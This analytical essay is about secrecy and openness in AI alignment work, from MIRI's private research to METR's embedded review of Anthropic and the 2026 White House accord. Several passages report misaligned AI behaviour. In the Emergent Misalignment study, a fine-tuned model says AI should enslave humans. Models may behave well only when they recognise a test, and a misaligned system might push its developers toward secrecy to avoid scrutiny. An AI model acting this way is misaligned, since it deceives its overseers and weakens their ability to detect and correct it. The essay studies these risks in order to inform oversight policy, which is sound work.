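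Soares wanted secrecy mainly because nobody can tell in advance whether an alignment insight will also advance capabilities. He compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so that the user knows how large the rounding error could be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and an alignment result like that would be safe to publish. A programmer can build a system that recognizes cats without thinking much about probability theory, but the people who invented machine learning relied on it. Soares thought his group's results might resemble either one, and that finding out which could take years.

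Secrecy was also supposed to help the researchers think. Many of them shied away from ideas that might be dangerous, and Soares suspected the deepest insights were among those ideas. At retreats where everyone had agreed to share nothing, they reported thinking more freely. David Manheim, who knew the same problem from biosecurity, agreed that having to separate what you think about from what you discuss is a real burden. The retreats are weak evidence, though, because people can feel productive without making progress.

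Soares gave less weight to focus, though he noted that scientists have often done early-stage work alone or far from colleagues. He also thought MIRI's half-formed ideas would be of little use to others. Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with notes on electricity and magnetism, and most scientists could wait until James Clerk Maxwell had reduced them to a few equations. But the example also supports sharing unfinished work, since Maxwell found the equations by reading Faraday.

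MIRI expected secrecy to make it harder to recruit, raise money and get feedback, but still predicted "a significant net speed-up". Other secret programs accepted some loss of speed (*c*) in exchange for protection, whereas MIRI expected *c* to be negative.

Commenters on Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018) had mixed reactions to MIRI's policy of keeping work private. Ben Pace thought the policy was sensible because it improved focus, but called it a very bad strategy for building a field. Donald Hobson pointed out that future recruits would have less to study before they applied. Alex Turner, who was planning a dissertation on related problems, did not look forward to duplicating insights that MIRI already had.

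### What came of the research

Secrecy soon made it harder to judge MIRI's progress. According to MIRI's review of 2018, Scott Garrabrant, who led its more mathematical research, had predicted how much progress the year's published work would show in five areas. The published work fell short of his predictions in three of them, but more of the research had stayed private than he expected, so the comparison was a poor guide to actual progress. MIRI then stopped registering such predictions because it could not foresee what it would publish. It described progress on the new projects as steady but "significantly slower than we'd like", and partly blamed the usual delays in writing software.

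Soares reported in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (December 2020) that the private project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, no longer had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. They thought it was moving too slowly, given how soon human-level AI might arrive. Some staff left MIRI, and others tried to rescue parts of the research.

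The expected funding problems did not occur. MIRI's budget was $2.1 million in 2017, and it spent more than $7.4 million in 2020, the year it gave up on the project. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, gave MIRI $4.38 million that year. This support let MIRI work without distraction, but most donors could not judge the research they were paying for. Recruitment also held up fairly well. MIRI had wanted to add ten researchers by the end of 2019 and, partway through that year, thought it would most likely add six to eight.

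Edward Kmett, one of the early recruits, later became head of software at Groq, a company that makes AI chips. He was already a well-known programmer when he was recruited, which a young researcher would not have been.

Another push in 2020 and 2021 did no better. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a staff member called the push the right bet but said it had produced "(essentially) nothing". The project was ambitious and had many people working on a speculative idea, and the staff member concluded that smaller, clearer projects succeed more often.

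In 2018 MIRI decided to leave outreach to others, but five years later it made outreach its main work. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research and said it wanted governments to agree to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans. Its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained that MIRI had lost hope of anyone solving alignment in time, while politicians and the public were taking the danger more seriously than expected. One staff member disagreed, arguing that research was still MIRI's greater strength and that regulators and AI companies needed better technical arguments.

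### Was secrecy to blame?

Soares offered three possible explanations in 2020. His team might have carried out the plan badly, the problem might be too hard, or the underlying theory might be wrong. He did not know which was right. Outsiders know much less, because MIRI has published little of the code or theory that engineers and mathematicians would need to look for mistakes.

The choice of approach probably mattered most. Replacing gradient descent was very ambitious, and companies that kept using it were soon building far more capable models. A major funder had also expressed strong reservations about MIRI's mathematical research in 2017, when more of it was public. The difficulty of the problem must also explain some of the failure, because nobody working in the open had solved it either.

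Secrecy could still have made things worse, since outside critics might have talked MIRI out of the approach sooner or found a way to save it. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* describes a later project with Soares that seems to have had a different problem, one that public projects can have too. Kwa was "pretty underwhelmed" with what they produced and thought the project had not generated enough concrete problems to work on.

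MIRI also seems to have kept secrets from its own staff. Jessica Taylor worked there from 2015 to 2017, before the public announcement. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, she recalls that managers told researchers not to ask each other about their work, so that nobody would have to admit having a secret project. Researchers were supposed to talk to an executive, who could connect people with similar projects. One commenter didn't object to keeping ideas about building human-level AI off the internet, but called this kind of secrecy between colleagues "nuts". Soares later replied to another of Taylor's posts that many of her claims were rooted in truth but distorted. If she is right about this rule, a small nonprofit had copied Groves's compartmentalization, which Oppenheimer had refused to impose on exploratory work at Los Alamos.

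MIRI deserves credit for abandoning its favorite project within four years and saying so publicly, whereas Soviet physicists took seven years to drop the Tube. But MIRI revealed less about its failure than GCHQ did when it published SOLILOQUY and the attack on it. Alignment researchers learned that MIRI's idea had failed but not what the idea was, so one of them could easily spend years on it again.

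A paper that MIRI did release had much more influence. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and four colleagues, including Garrabrant, published *Risks from Learned Optimization*. They argued that training could produce a system with goals of its own, which might behave well only until training was over. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere later designed experiments to look for such behavior. MIRI presumably released the work it expected others to find useful, so the comparison is unfair to the private research. But outsiders know of nothing comparable that came from that research.

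### Conjecture and the interpretability debate

Conjecture, a company in London, tried to write more precise rules. Several of its founders knew open research from EleutherAI, an online group that built language models and gave them away. In 2022 Conjecture published its internal policy on hazardous information, by which it meant information that would speed up the arrival of human-level AI. The policy sorted projects into secret, private and public. Conjecture assumed that some alignment work would turn up ways to make AI more capable.

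Conjecture also knew that secrecy could hurt its own research. "99% of ideas are not solutions, they are brain food," it wrote, and such ideas are valuable only if people share them. Sharing also helps managers avoid duplicate projects and check that people are doing useful work.

It's hard to say how well the policy worked. In 2023 Conjecture turned to "cognitive emulation", a plan to build AI systems that reason in ways people can follow, but it published only an outline. Its chief executive, Connor Leahy, became a prominent campaigner for limits on AI. His colleague Andrea Miotti founded ControlAI, which lobbies for such limits. As at MIRI, people who had worked privately on a technical solution ended up trying to persuade the public.

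The argument about publishing reached the wider field in 2023 and concerned interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations. That April, Soares wrote that interpretability researchers should keep their work closed if it began to show how to make models much more capable. Later that month, in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan recommended that researchers decide case by case, first showing risky results to a few trusted people and publishing the rest.

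Interpretability research had already spilled over into capabilities work at least once. In 2022 Anthropic described induction heads, parts of a language model that detect a repeated sequence and continue it. Later that year a team mostly from Stanford tested for this ability while designing H3, an alternative to the transformer, the standard language model design. Clear cases of interpretability research speeding up a frontier lab are harder to find, but a lab that benefited would have little reason to announce it.

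Most interpretability researchers kept publishing. In October 2023 Anthropic released a study of sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal activity into pieces that people can often name. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues had published a similar result a few weeks earlier, so Anthropic would have gained very little by withholding its study.

Other labs adopted sparse autoencoders and discovered their limits. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that it had tested them on a practical task, detecting harmful intentions in users' requests. A much simpler technique worked better, and the team cut back its research on sparse autoencoders. If Anthropic had been the only group with the method, it would have had to discover those limits alone.

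### What frontier labs publish and what they keep

Frontier labs publish many safety findings but say little about how they train their models. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. It also reported a claim that the company had blocked a paper unflattering to its Gemini model. A six-month delay slows other researchers somewhat, but blocking unflattering results would be worse, because outsiders most need those results to judge a company's safety.

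The labs also keep secrets from their own staff. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* described "information tenting" at OpenAI. During the development of o1, employees had to check that a colleague was in the project's "tent" before discussing it in a shared office. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had defended a similar practice in a 2023 podcast interview, saying that a company of a thousand people who all know every secret is certain to have a leaker and a spy. These compartments mainly protect information about capabilities, but they can also hinder alignment researchers, who may need to know how colleagues trained a model before they can understand why it misbehaves.

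Labs have found ways to criticize each other without revealing their training methods. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own alignment tests on each other's publicly released models and published the results. Like Los Alamos and Livermore, each company got criticism from a rival it did not control.

Safe Superintelligence is much quieter. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. It had raised $3 billion by April 2025, but by late 2025 it had released no model and published almost nothing about its research. Its name and a short mission statement were therefore almost the only evidence outsiders had that it was working on safety. In November 2025 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had come to place more value on showing the public powerful AI as it is developed, because people find it hard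 to imagine what they haven't seen.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic lets outside reviewers see some of what it won't publish. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information about the company's safety work could help malicious people, while other details, such as those about computing power and training, are commercially sensitive. Evaluators may study this material and publish their conclusions. This resembles the review that JASON's members, who hold security clearances, provide to the American government.

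METR, the nonprofit that also investigated OpenAI's escaped agents, used this access to study whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August to October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

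They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

The evidence readers can see comes mainly from an index that combines many benchmark scores. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but other methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4.

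Readers can't tell how far the private evidence narrows that range. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which had the right to remove nonpublic information, removed most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. The company said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and an analysis of what might slow the research. That analysis would help outsiders judge whether the acceleration will continue.

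Anthropic had a good reason for its redactions, since detailed training data could help a less careful competitor. But Anthropic was also the company under review, and it decided what readers could see. METR at least had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It took no payment from Anthropic, but it acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticized redactions. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion.

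The access was still very valuable because it revealed something that well-informed outsiders had missed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Data from unreleased models showed that the change in pace went beyond a single jump, which someone looking only at public models could still have disputed. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report, and wants Congress to read the full version.

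METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that in its private report, the company put its central estimate just below a twofold speedup, said this was more likely too high than too low, and considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that report. The public statement was defensible, but it left out how close the company thought it was to the threshold.

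METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Other reviews have found smaller problems. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepts that the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models was low but disputes part of the company's argument. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that the company had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". The mistake was minor, but the survey was small and Anthropic was using it as evidence that its models could not yet automate research.

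Some of the missing information wouldn't help a competitor build a better model. Anthropic also reported a survey in which staff said its Mythos model made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks the company what the survey question was and how long people spent answering it. Publishing those details would help outsiders interpret the figure.

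### A result that anyone could test

Publication opens research to people a company would not have thought to choose as outside reviewers. In February 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment*. They had trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not warn the user. When asked about unrelated subjects, the trained model gave dangerous advice and said that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, about 20 percent of its answers were misaligned.

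The researchers also trained a model on examples in which the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. That model did not become misaligned, which suggests that the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the code itself.

It was still unclear how general the effect was, because it was weaker in the openly available models they tried, and those models often gave incoherent answers. By June, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues had reproduced it with bad medical, financial and sports advice, so it did not depend on code. They raised the share of coherent answers from 67 to 99 percent. They also produced the effect in a model with only half a billion weights, so other researchers could now study it with little computing power.

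OpenAI published its own follow-up the same month. Its researchers found patterns of activity inside the model that controlled the bad behavior, including one associated with a "toxic persona". They also found that training a misaligned model on a few hundred good examples was enough to correct it. Betley and his colleagues could not have looked for those patterns in GPT-4o, because OpenAI let customers train the model but not examine its internal activity.

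## How do proposals for closed alignment work compare with the record?

Proposals for closed alignment work differ mainly in what they would hide and from whom. A developer can be open about some things and closed about others. OpenAI, for example, let outside researchers retrain GPT-4o without giving them the model itself. Of the four proposed designs, a guarded government project would hide the most. Selective disclosure would hide the least, since developers would guard their models and training methods but share the evidence about safety. The other two are a treaty restricting dangerous AI research, and secrecy inside companies, which is roughly how the industry works now.

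### A guarded government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for a government project in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI systems to take over AI research within a few years and quickly produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He thought whoever had it first would gain a decisive military advantage, so the US government would step in by 2027 or 2028, probably through contracts with the leading companies. He expected a few hundred researchers to then move to a secure site.

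His safety argument was mostly about time. He thought private companies could not keep Chinese spies out. If China stole the key methods, both countries would have to rush through the most dangerous stage of development, but a project with a secure lead of a year or two could spend some months on alignment. He also trusted the government's chain of command more than he would trust a company's chief executive.

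Later versions put less weight on safety. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" program to reach human-level AI first. A prominent reply, *Superintelligence Strategy*, came in March 2025 from the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that China would not stand by while the United States pursued a decisive advantage, and might sabotage the project.

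A country can also race against a rival that isn't racing. The Manhattan Project's scientists feared a German bomb, but Germany decided in 1942 against an all-out effort to build one. In the late 1950s, American planners prepared for hundreds of Soviet long-range missiles. A secret 1961 estimate put the number at four, when the United States had about forty. Secrecy on both sides made these mistakes harder to correct.

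The US government already keeps some of its AI oversight secret. In August 2026, Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the White House would not publish its framework for testing AI models, though it had gone through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill for civilian oversight, said AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned".

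### Research limits under a treaty

MIRI wants governments to restrict AI research everywhere, because its leaders no longer expect anyone to solve alignment in time without a halt. In November 2025 its governance researchers published a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would cap the computing power used to train any model, and inspectors would track AI chips to enforce the cap. It would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect.

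The ban on research exists because better methods would undermine the cap on computing power. If they keep halving the computing power needed to build a given model about every eight months, four years of open research would halve it six times. A developer who stayed under the cap could then build a model that would have needed 64 times as much computing power when the treaty began.

The proposed treaty is meant to slow research, so some of the evidence against secrecy counts in its favor. Sealing patents during the Second World War reduced follow-on work, an effect that would be harmful in alignment research but useful for slowing work on superintelligence. MIRI relied on its staff's goodwill to keep its research secret, whereas a treaty would have the force of law.

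Deciding what to ban is hard. Louis Turner did not realize in 1940 that his paper described the easiest route to a bomb, and officials could just as easily miss a dangerous AI paper or ban a useful one on interpretability. Governments may also cheat, as the Soviet Union did after it signed the treaty on biological weapons, and a ban would remove one way of catching them. Georgy Flerov guessed that the Americans were building a bomb because their papers had stopped, but if the law forbids everyone to publish on a subject, a lack of papers is no longer a sign of a secret program. Inspectors would have to rely on evidence from chips, site visits and informants.

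### Secrecy inside companies

Companies ordinarily keep secrets to prevent theft and copying by rivals. The safety argument for secrecy is that a careful company with a lead can slow down when something looks wrong, but loses that option if its methods are public. Keeping alignment work secret within a company requires no treaty or new agency, and the company can hire foreigners without waiting for security clearances.

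It also requires outsiders to trust the company to spend its lead on safety, which they can't check. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, expects company leaders to keep quiet for less noble reasons, which he set out in April 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. By AGI he means an AI system at least as good as the best human experts at every mental task. He guessed that the public already learned of new capabilities three to nine months late, and predicted that leaders would hide AGI for longer because they would fear a public backlash, faster competitors or a government shutdown.

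### Kokotajlo's case against training AGI in secret

Kokotajlo objects mainly that secrecy leaves too few people to judge whether the system is safe. A few dozen staff would test it, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. That group would admit few outside experts, because any of them might leak. Some decisions would be very hard. For example, engineers might be able to retrain the system so that people could monitor its reasoning, but the work would take time and money and make the system less capable, and nobody could be sure it was necessary.

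Engineers can expect to find and repair ordinary alignment failures. But some failures lead a system to stop people from noticing or fixing them, and even one of these could be catastrophic in a very capable system that people have trusted with access and responsibility. Kokotajlo thought a secret project would most likely end with a misaligned system that the few people judging it believed was aligned.

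He compares these judges to the physicists who asked whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and predicts they will have fewer calculations and more speculation. The example is awkward for him because a small secret group got that answer right. Livermore's X-ray laser supports him better, since the laboratory's director stopped an accurate correction from reaching the officials who needed it.

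Kokotajlo also expects companies to tell the president, partly out of duty and partly to protect the project. An uninformed president might listen to a whistleblower and shut it down, whereas one who already knew the secret would see the whistleblower as a traitor. The few people who knew would also control an extraordinarily powerful system, and he worries that even well-meaning people would be tempted to abuse it.

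He used to favor secrecy because he thought announcements would make rivals race harder, but he changed his mind after concluding that they were already racing about as hard as they could. He also expects the Chinese government to find out through spying even if the American public doesn't. Stalin learned about the Manhattan Project through spies while it was still hidden from almost all of Congress.

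His alternative is a form of selective disclosure. The weights would stay secret, so that terrorists could not run the model without safeguards, and companies would promise to do the following:

- publish their best internal scores once their models pass an agreed level of ability
- let at least 10,000 outside researchers use every model that is still in use inside the company, under heavy monitoring
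- publish a safety case, keep it up to date and invite comments
- let employees criticize the safety case in public without asking permission

He estimated that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the safety case and looking for misalignment. Executives would still make the decisions, but they would hear from many more people first. He said he was "not confident" in the argument and less confident in these particular policies.

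### Rivals, misuse and power

The best objections to the essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* came from readers on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post. One reader pointed out that American companies probably don't spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. Disclosure might therefore tell an American rival a good deal it didn't already know, such as which line of research was working. Disclosure would also help rivals raise money and give them a better model to distill.

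Another reader answered that the rule should bind every company, so that none gives things away alone. It then matters whether a leading company spends more on safety when its American rivals are far behind. The reader also thought that people in the industry and their investors already basically know what is happening. Politicians and the public don't, and they can dismiss rumors of a breakthrough as hype unless the source is credible. Buck's guess that insiders are only a couple of months ahead fits this view.

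A rule that makes every company share its secrets could favor those that spend less on safety. The companies that guard their secrets best would lose the most, and they may also be the ones that spend the most on safety. One reader expected that more transparency would probably increase spending on safety, but gave a 2 to 20 percent chance that public pressure would reduce it.

Misuse is a harder problem. Some alignment researchers need versions of a model that don't refuse dangerous requests, and the companies had not been sharing those versions even with academics. Monitoring is less useful than it seems, because a researcher testing whether a model will help build a biological weapon sends the same messages as someone who wants to build one. Readers suggested giving each researcher a small allowance and having people check about 0.1 percent of conversations. If 10,000 researchers each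 held 100 conversations a day, people would have to read 1,000 conversations daily, which a company with thousands of employees could manage.

Vetting would not keep every spy out of a group of 10,000 researchers. Even at the Manhattan Project's low rate of spying, the group could include several. These spies could learn what the model does and perhaps distill some of its skills, but they could not copy its weights.

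Kokotajlo's worry about power drew a different objection, that openness would not settle who chooses the system's goals. Nobody has a reliable way to combine the wishes of a whole population, let alone humanity, so a small group would choose anyway. This is a good reply to the hope that disclosure would spread power, but it doesn't address the argument about finding mistakes.

His plan also has a gap that the readers did not raise. Researchers who can only send messages to a model can observe its behavior but not its internal workings, and some of the best evidence on emergent misalignment came from studying those workings. A smaller group would need to work in the company's offices with its internal tools.

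### How the designs compare

| | Government project | Treaty limits | Company secrecy | Selective disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much talent is inside? | A few hundred cleared people | Anyone, on permitted subjects | The company's staff | The company's staff and thousands of outsiders |
| Is failure visible? | To insiders and a few officials | In permitted research, yes; secret violations are hard to see | To insiders, until an accident or a leak | To outsiders, if they can test the model and read the safety case |
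| Can a second team check? | If the government funds a rival or admits cleared reviewers | In permitted research, yes | If the company invites one | Yes, though most would see only behavior |
| Who must use the results? | The project alone, if it can stop everyone else | Every country must obey the limits | Every developer, but most won't get them | Every developer, and they can get them |
| How long must the secret hold? | Until the system is safe, perhaps for years | Until someone solves alignment | As long as the lead matters | For weights, while the model is dangerous; for findings, not at all |

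A government could repair some of the weaknesses of a secret project. It could let foreigners in, as the Manhattan Project did, because a citizens-only rule would exclude many of the best researchers. It could also pay for a second laboratory, as both superpowers did for weapons design. A government can guard a site against foreign spies better than a company can, and it doesn't have to release a product every few months. But it would be the only customer for its own work, like the Soviet state, which didn't formally drop an unpromising bomb design until 1955.

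How much these strengths matter depends on how long alignment takes. Aschenbrenner thought some months of extra work might be enough, in which case a year of secrecy could be very valuable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. The record of technical secrets suggests that a lead could last one to five years at best, and recent AI leads have been much shorter. So if Lifland is right, a secret project can't gain enough time however good its security is, and China would have to agree to slow down too.

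Selective disclosure does best on most of these questions because its main secret, the file of weights, is also the easiest to guard. Its weakness is that the company chooses what to disclose, as METR found at Anthropic.

### A misaligned system can pass its test

Comparing secret alignment work to the Manhattan Project makes it look more promising than it is. The test explosion in New Mexico showed that the bomb worked, no matter how poorly the laboratories had shared information. A good result on an alignment test is much weaker evidence that a system is aligned, because a misaligned system may behave well when it recognizes the test.

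Cryptography is a closer parallel, because no test shows that a cipher is secure. Secret work can still produce good designs, such as the tables IBM and the NSA produced for DES, but outsiders had no good reason to trust those tables until they had attacked the cipher themselves. AI is harder to check in one respect, because a model, unlike a cipher, may behave differently when someone is studying it.

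An AI system could also influence how secret its project is, which the Manhattan Project's bombs could not do. One reader of Kokotajlo's essay pointed out that a misaligned system would benefit from having few people examine it, so it might encourage its developers to stay quiet even if they had intended to publish. The risk would grow if automated researchers did most of the work and executives got their advice from the same system.

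### One careful developer is not enough

A weapons program succeeds if it builds a weapon and others can't, but an alignment method usually has to reach everyone who builds powerful AI. Suppose that five companies each have a 10 percent chance of building a disastrously misaligned system, and that these chances are independent. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. If one company finds a method that cuts its own risk to 1 percent and keeps it private, the overall chance falls only to 1 − (0.99 × 0.9⁴), or about 35 percent. If all five use the method, the overall chance falls to 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5 percent.

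These invented numbers can also be used to examine capability spillover. Suppose publishing the method speeds up everyone's work, which cancels part of the benefit. In this example, publishing is still better than secrecy unless it leaves each company with a risk above about 8 percent, so an alignment result would need very bad side effects to be worth hiding from the other four companies.

The answer changes if the first company or country to succeed can stop the rest. Aschenbrenner hoped that an American lead would let Washington set the terms for everyone else. Only one project would then need the method. This is a coherent reason for secrecy, and probably the best one. But it relies on a single project to judge its own system correctly, and it would give that project the extraordinary power that worries Kokotajlo.

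Nuclear weapons offer one precedent for sharing safety methods with an enemy. In the 1960s the United States fitted many of its weapons with permissive action links, locks that stop anyone from setting off a weapon without a code. American officials spoke openly about the locks, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to adopt them, but kept the weapon designs secret.

Sharing did not always work. *The New York Times* reported in 2007 that the American government had considered giving such locks to Pakistan after the September 2001 attacks but decided that the law did not allow it. Pakistani officials, for their part, suspected that American devices might contain a hidden kill switch. A Chinese developer could reasonably have the same suspicion about an American alignment method that came without an explanation, and would be much more likely to use one that its own researchers could examine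 in detail.

### The White House accord and its auditors

The arrangements under way in late 2026 are mostly early forms of selective disclosure. On 29 September, President Trump signed an accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the companies promised to put in place controls to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of their models, hire an independent auditor to assess whether the controls work, and form a board committee to read the reports.

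In early December the companies agreed to have an internal safety team, an outside auditor and a plan for technical controls by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January, and the companies aim to hold the board committee's first meeting by then, but they set no deadline for the auditors to finish any work.

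The accord has no enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, who doubts that anyone should put so much faith in self-policing. The accord says that Congress may later turn its steps into law.

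The auditors of closed alignment work will resemble the cleared reviewers of weapons programs. But JASON's members can be blunt because they have other sponsors and outside jobs, and an auditor whose income depends on one AI company has neither. If the auditor's report also goes only to the company's board, the board can ignore findings it dislikes.

Auditors' access matters as much as whom they work for. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that outsiders have often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Such a test could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development. It also reveals little about whether the company's monitoring covers all the places where its staff use the model. Apollo, a safety lab that tests models for deception, therefore wants evaluators to work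 inside the companies with the same access as employees. It hopes to do some of this work itself, but the break-in is good evidence for its argument.

Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outsiders access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR's staff have company equipment and desks. METR will publish its risk assessments, subject to redactions. Anthropic is also using SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and was in early talks with Hugging Face, which would have strong motivation to criticize it. Six people with deep access and 10,000 with shallow access would find different problems, so a company would ideally have both.

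OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo, on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choices but points out that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. METR now works with both companies, so unlike a reviewer with a single client, it can compare them and could continue its work if it lost access to one.

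Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that there are no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no agreement on who should pay them. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such evaluation over five years. The money could train many evaluators. But Accenture also makes money by helping clients use AI, so it may be slower than METR to say that a popular model is unsafe.

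Apollo suggests a sensible format in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The developer makes specific safety claims, evaluators try to prove each one false, and the public gets the results. For instance, an evaluator can check the claim that every internal agent is monitored and report the result without revealing how the company trains its models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants a law requiring all frontier companies to admit evaluators, which would stop a company from removing evaluators it dislikes.

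### Safety information shared among rivals

Companies are also sharing safety information with each other but not with the public. In September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, and compared this to the airline industry, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The three also plan to launch their own safety standards body by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

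Private sharing suits some information well. If a company discovers a way around its model's safeguards that also works on other models, it can warn their developers before attackers find out. The 1970 task force advised much the same for weaknesses that engineers had not yet fixed. Similar sharing may have protected follow-on work on some of the sealed wartime inventions.

The companies are competitors, so they may break antitrust law by cooperating. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a September lawsuit that accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, which could harm paying subscribers. Telling a rival about a dangerous failure seems much easier to defend than agreeing with it on when to release a product, but company lawyers may discourage both. In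 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), lawyers and scholars were still debating in November whether safety cooperation needs special protection.

Lehane said OpenAI did not need an exemption, but Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow one. It would cover information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. Companies would lose an excuse for not sharing this information, but they still would not be allowed to fix prices or release dates.

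Private sharing among Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also leaves out anyone they don't think of or don't trust. GCHQ told its allies about public-key cryptography, but not every engineer who could have used it found out. If Anthropic discovered that a promising safety method fails in very capable models and privately warned only Google and OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot would not hear of it, nor would a university researcher who might know how to fix the method.
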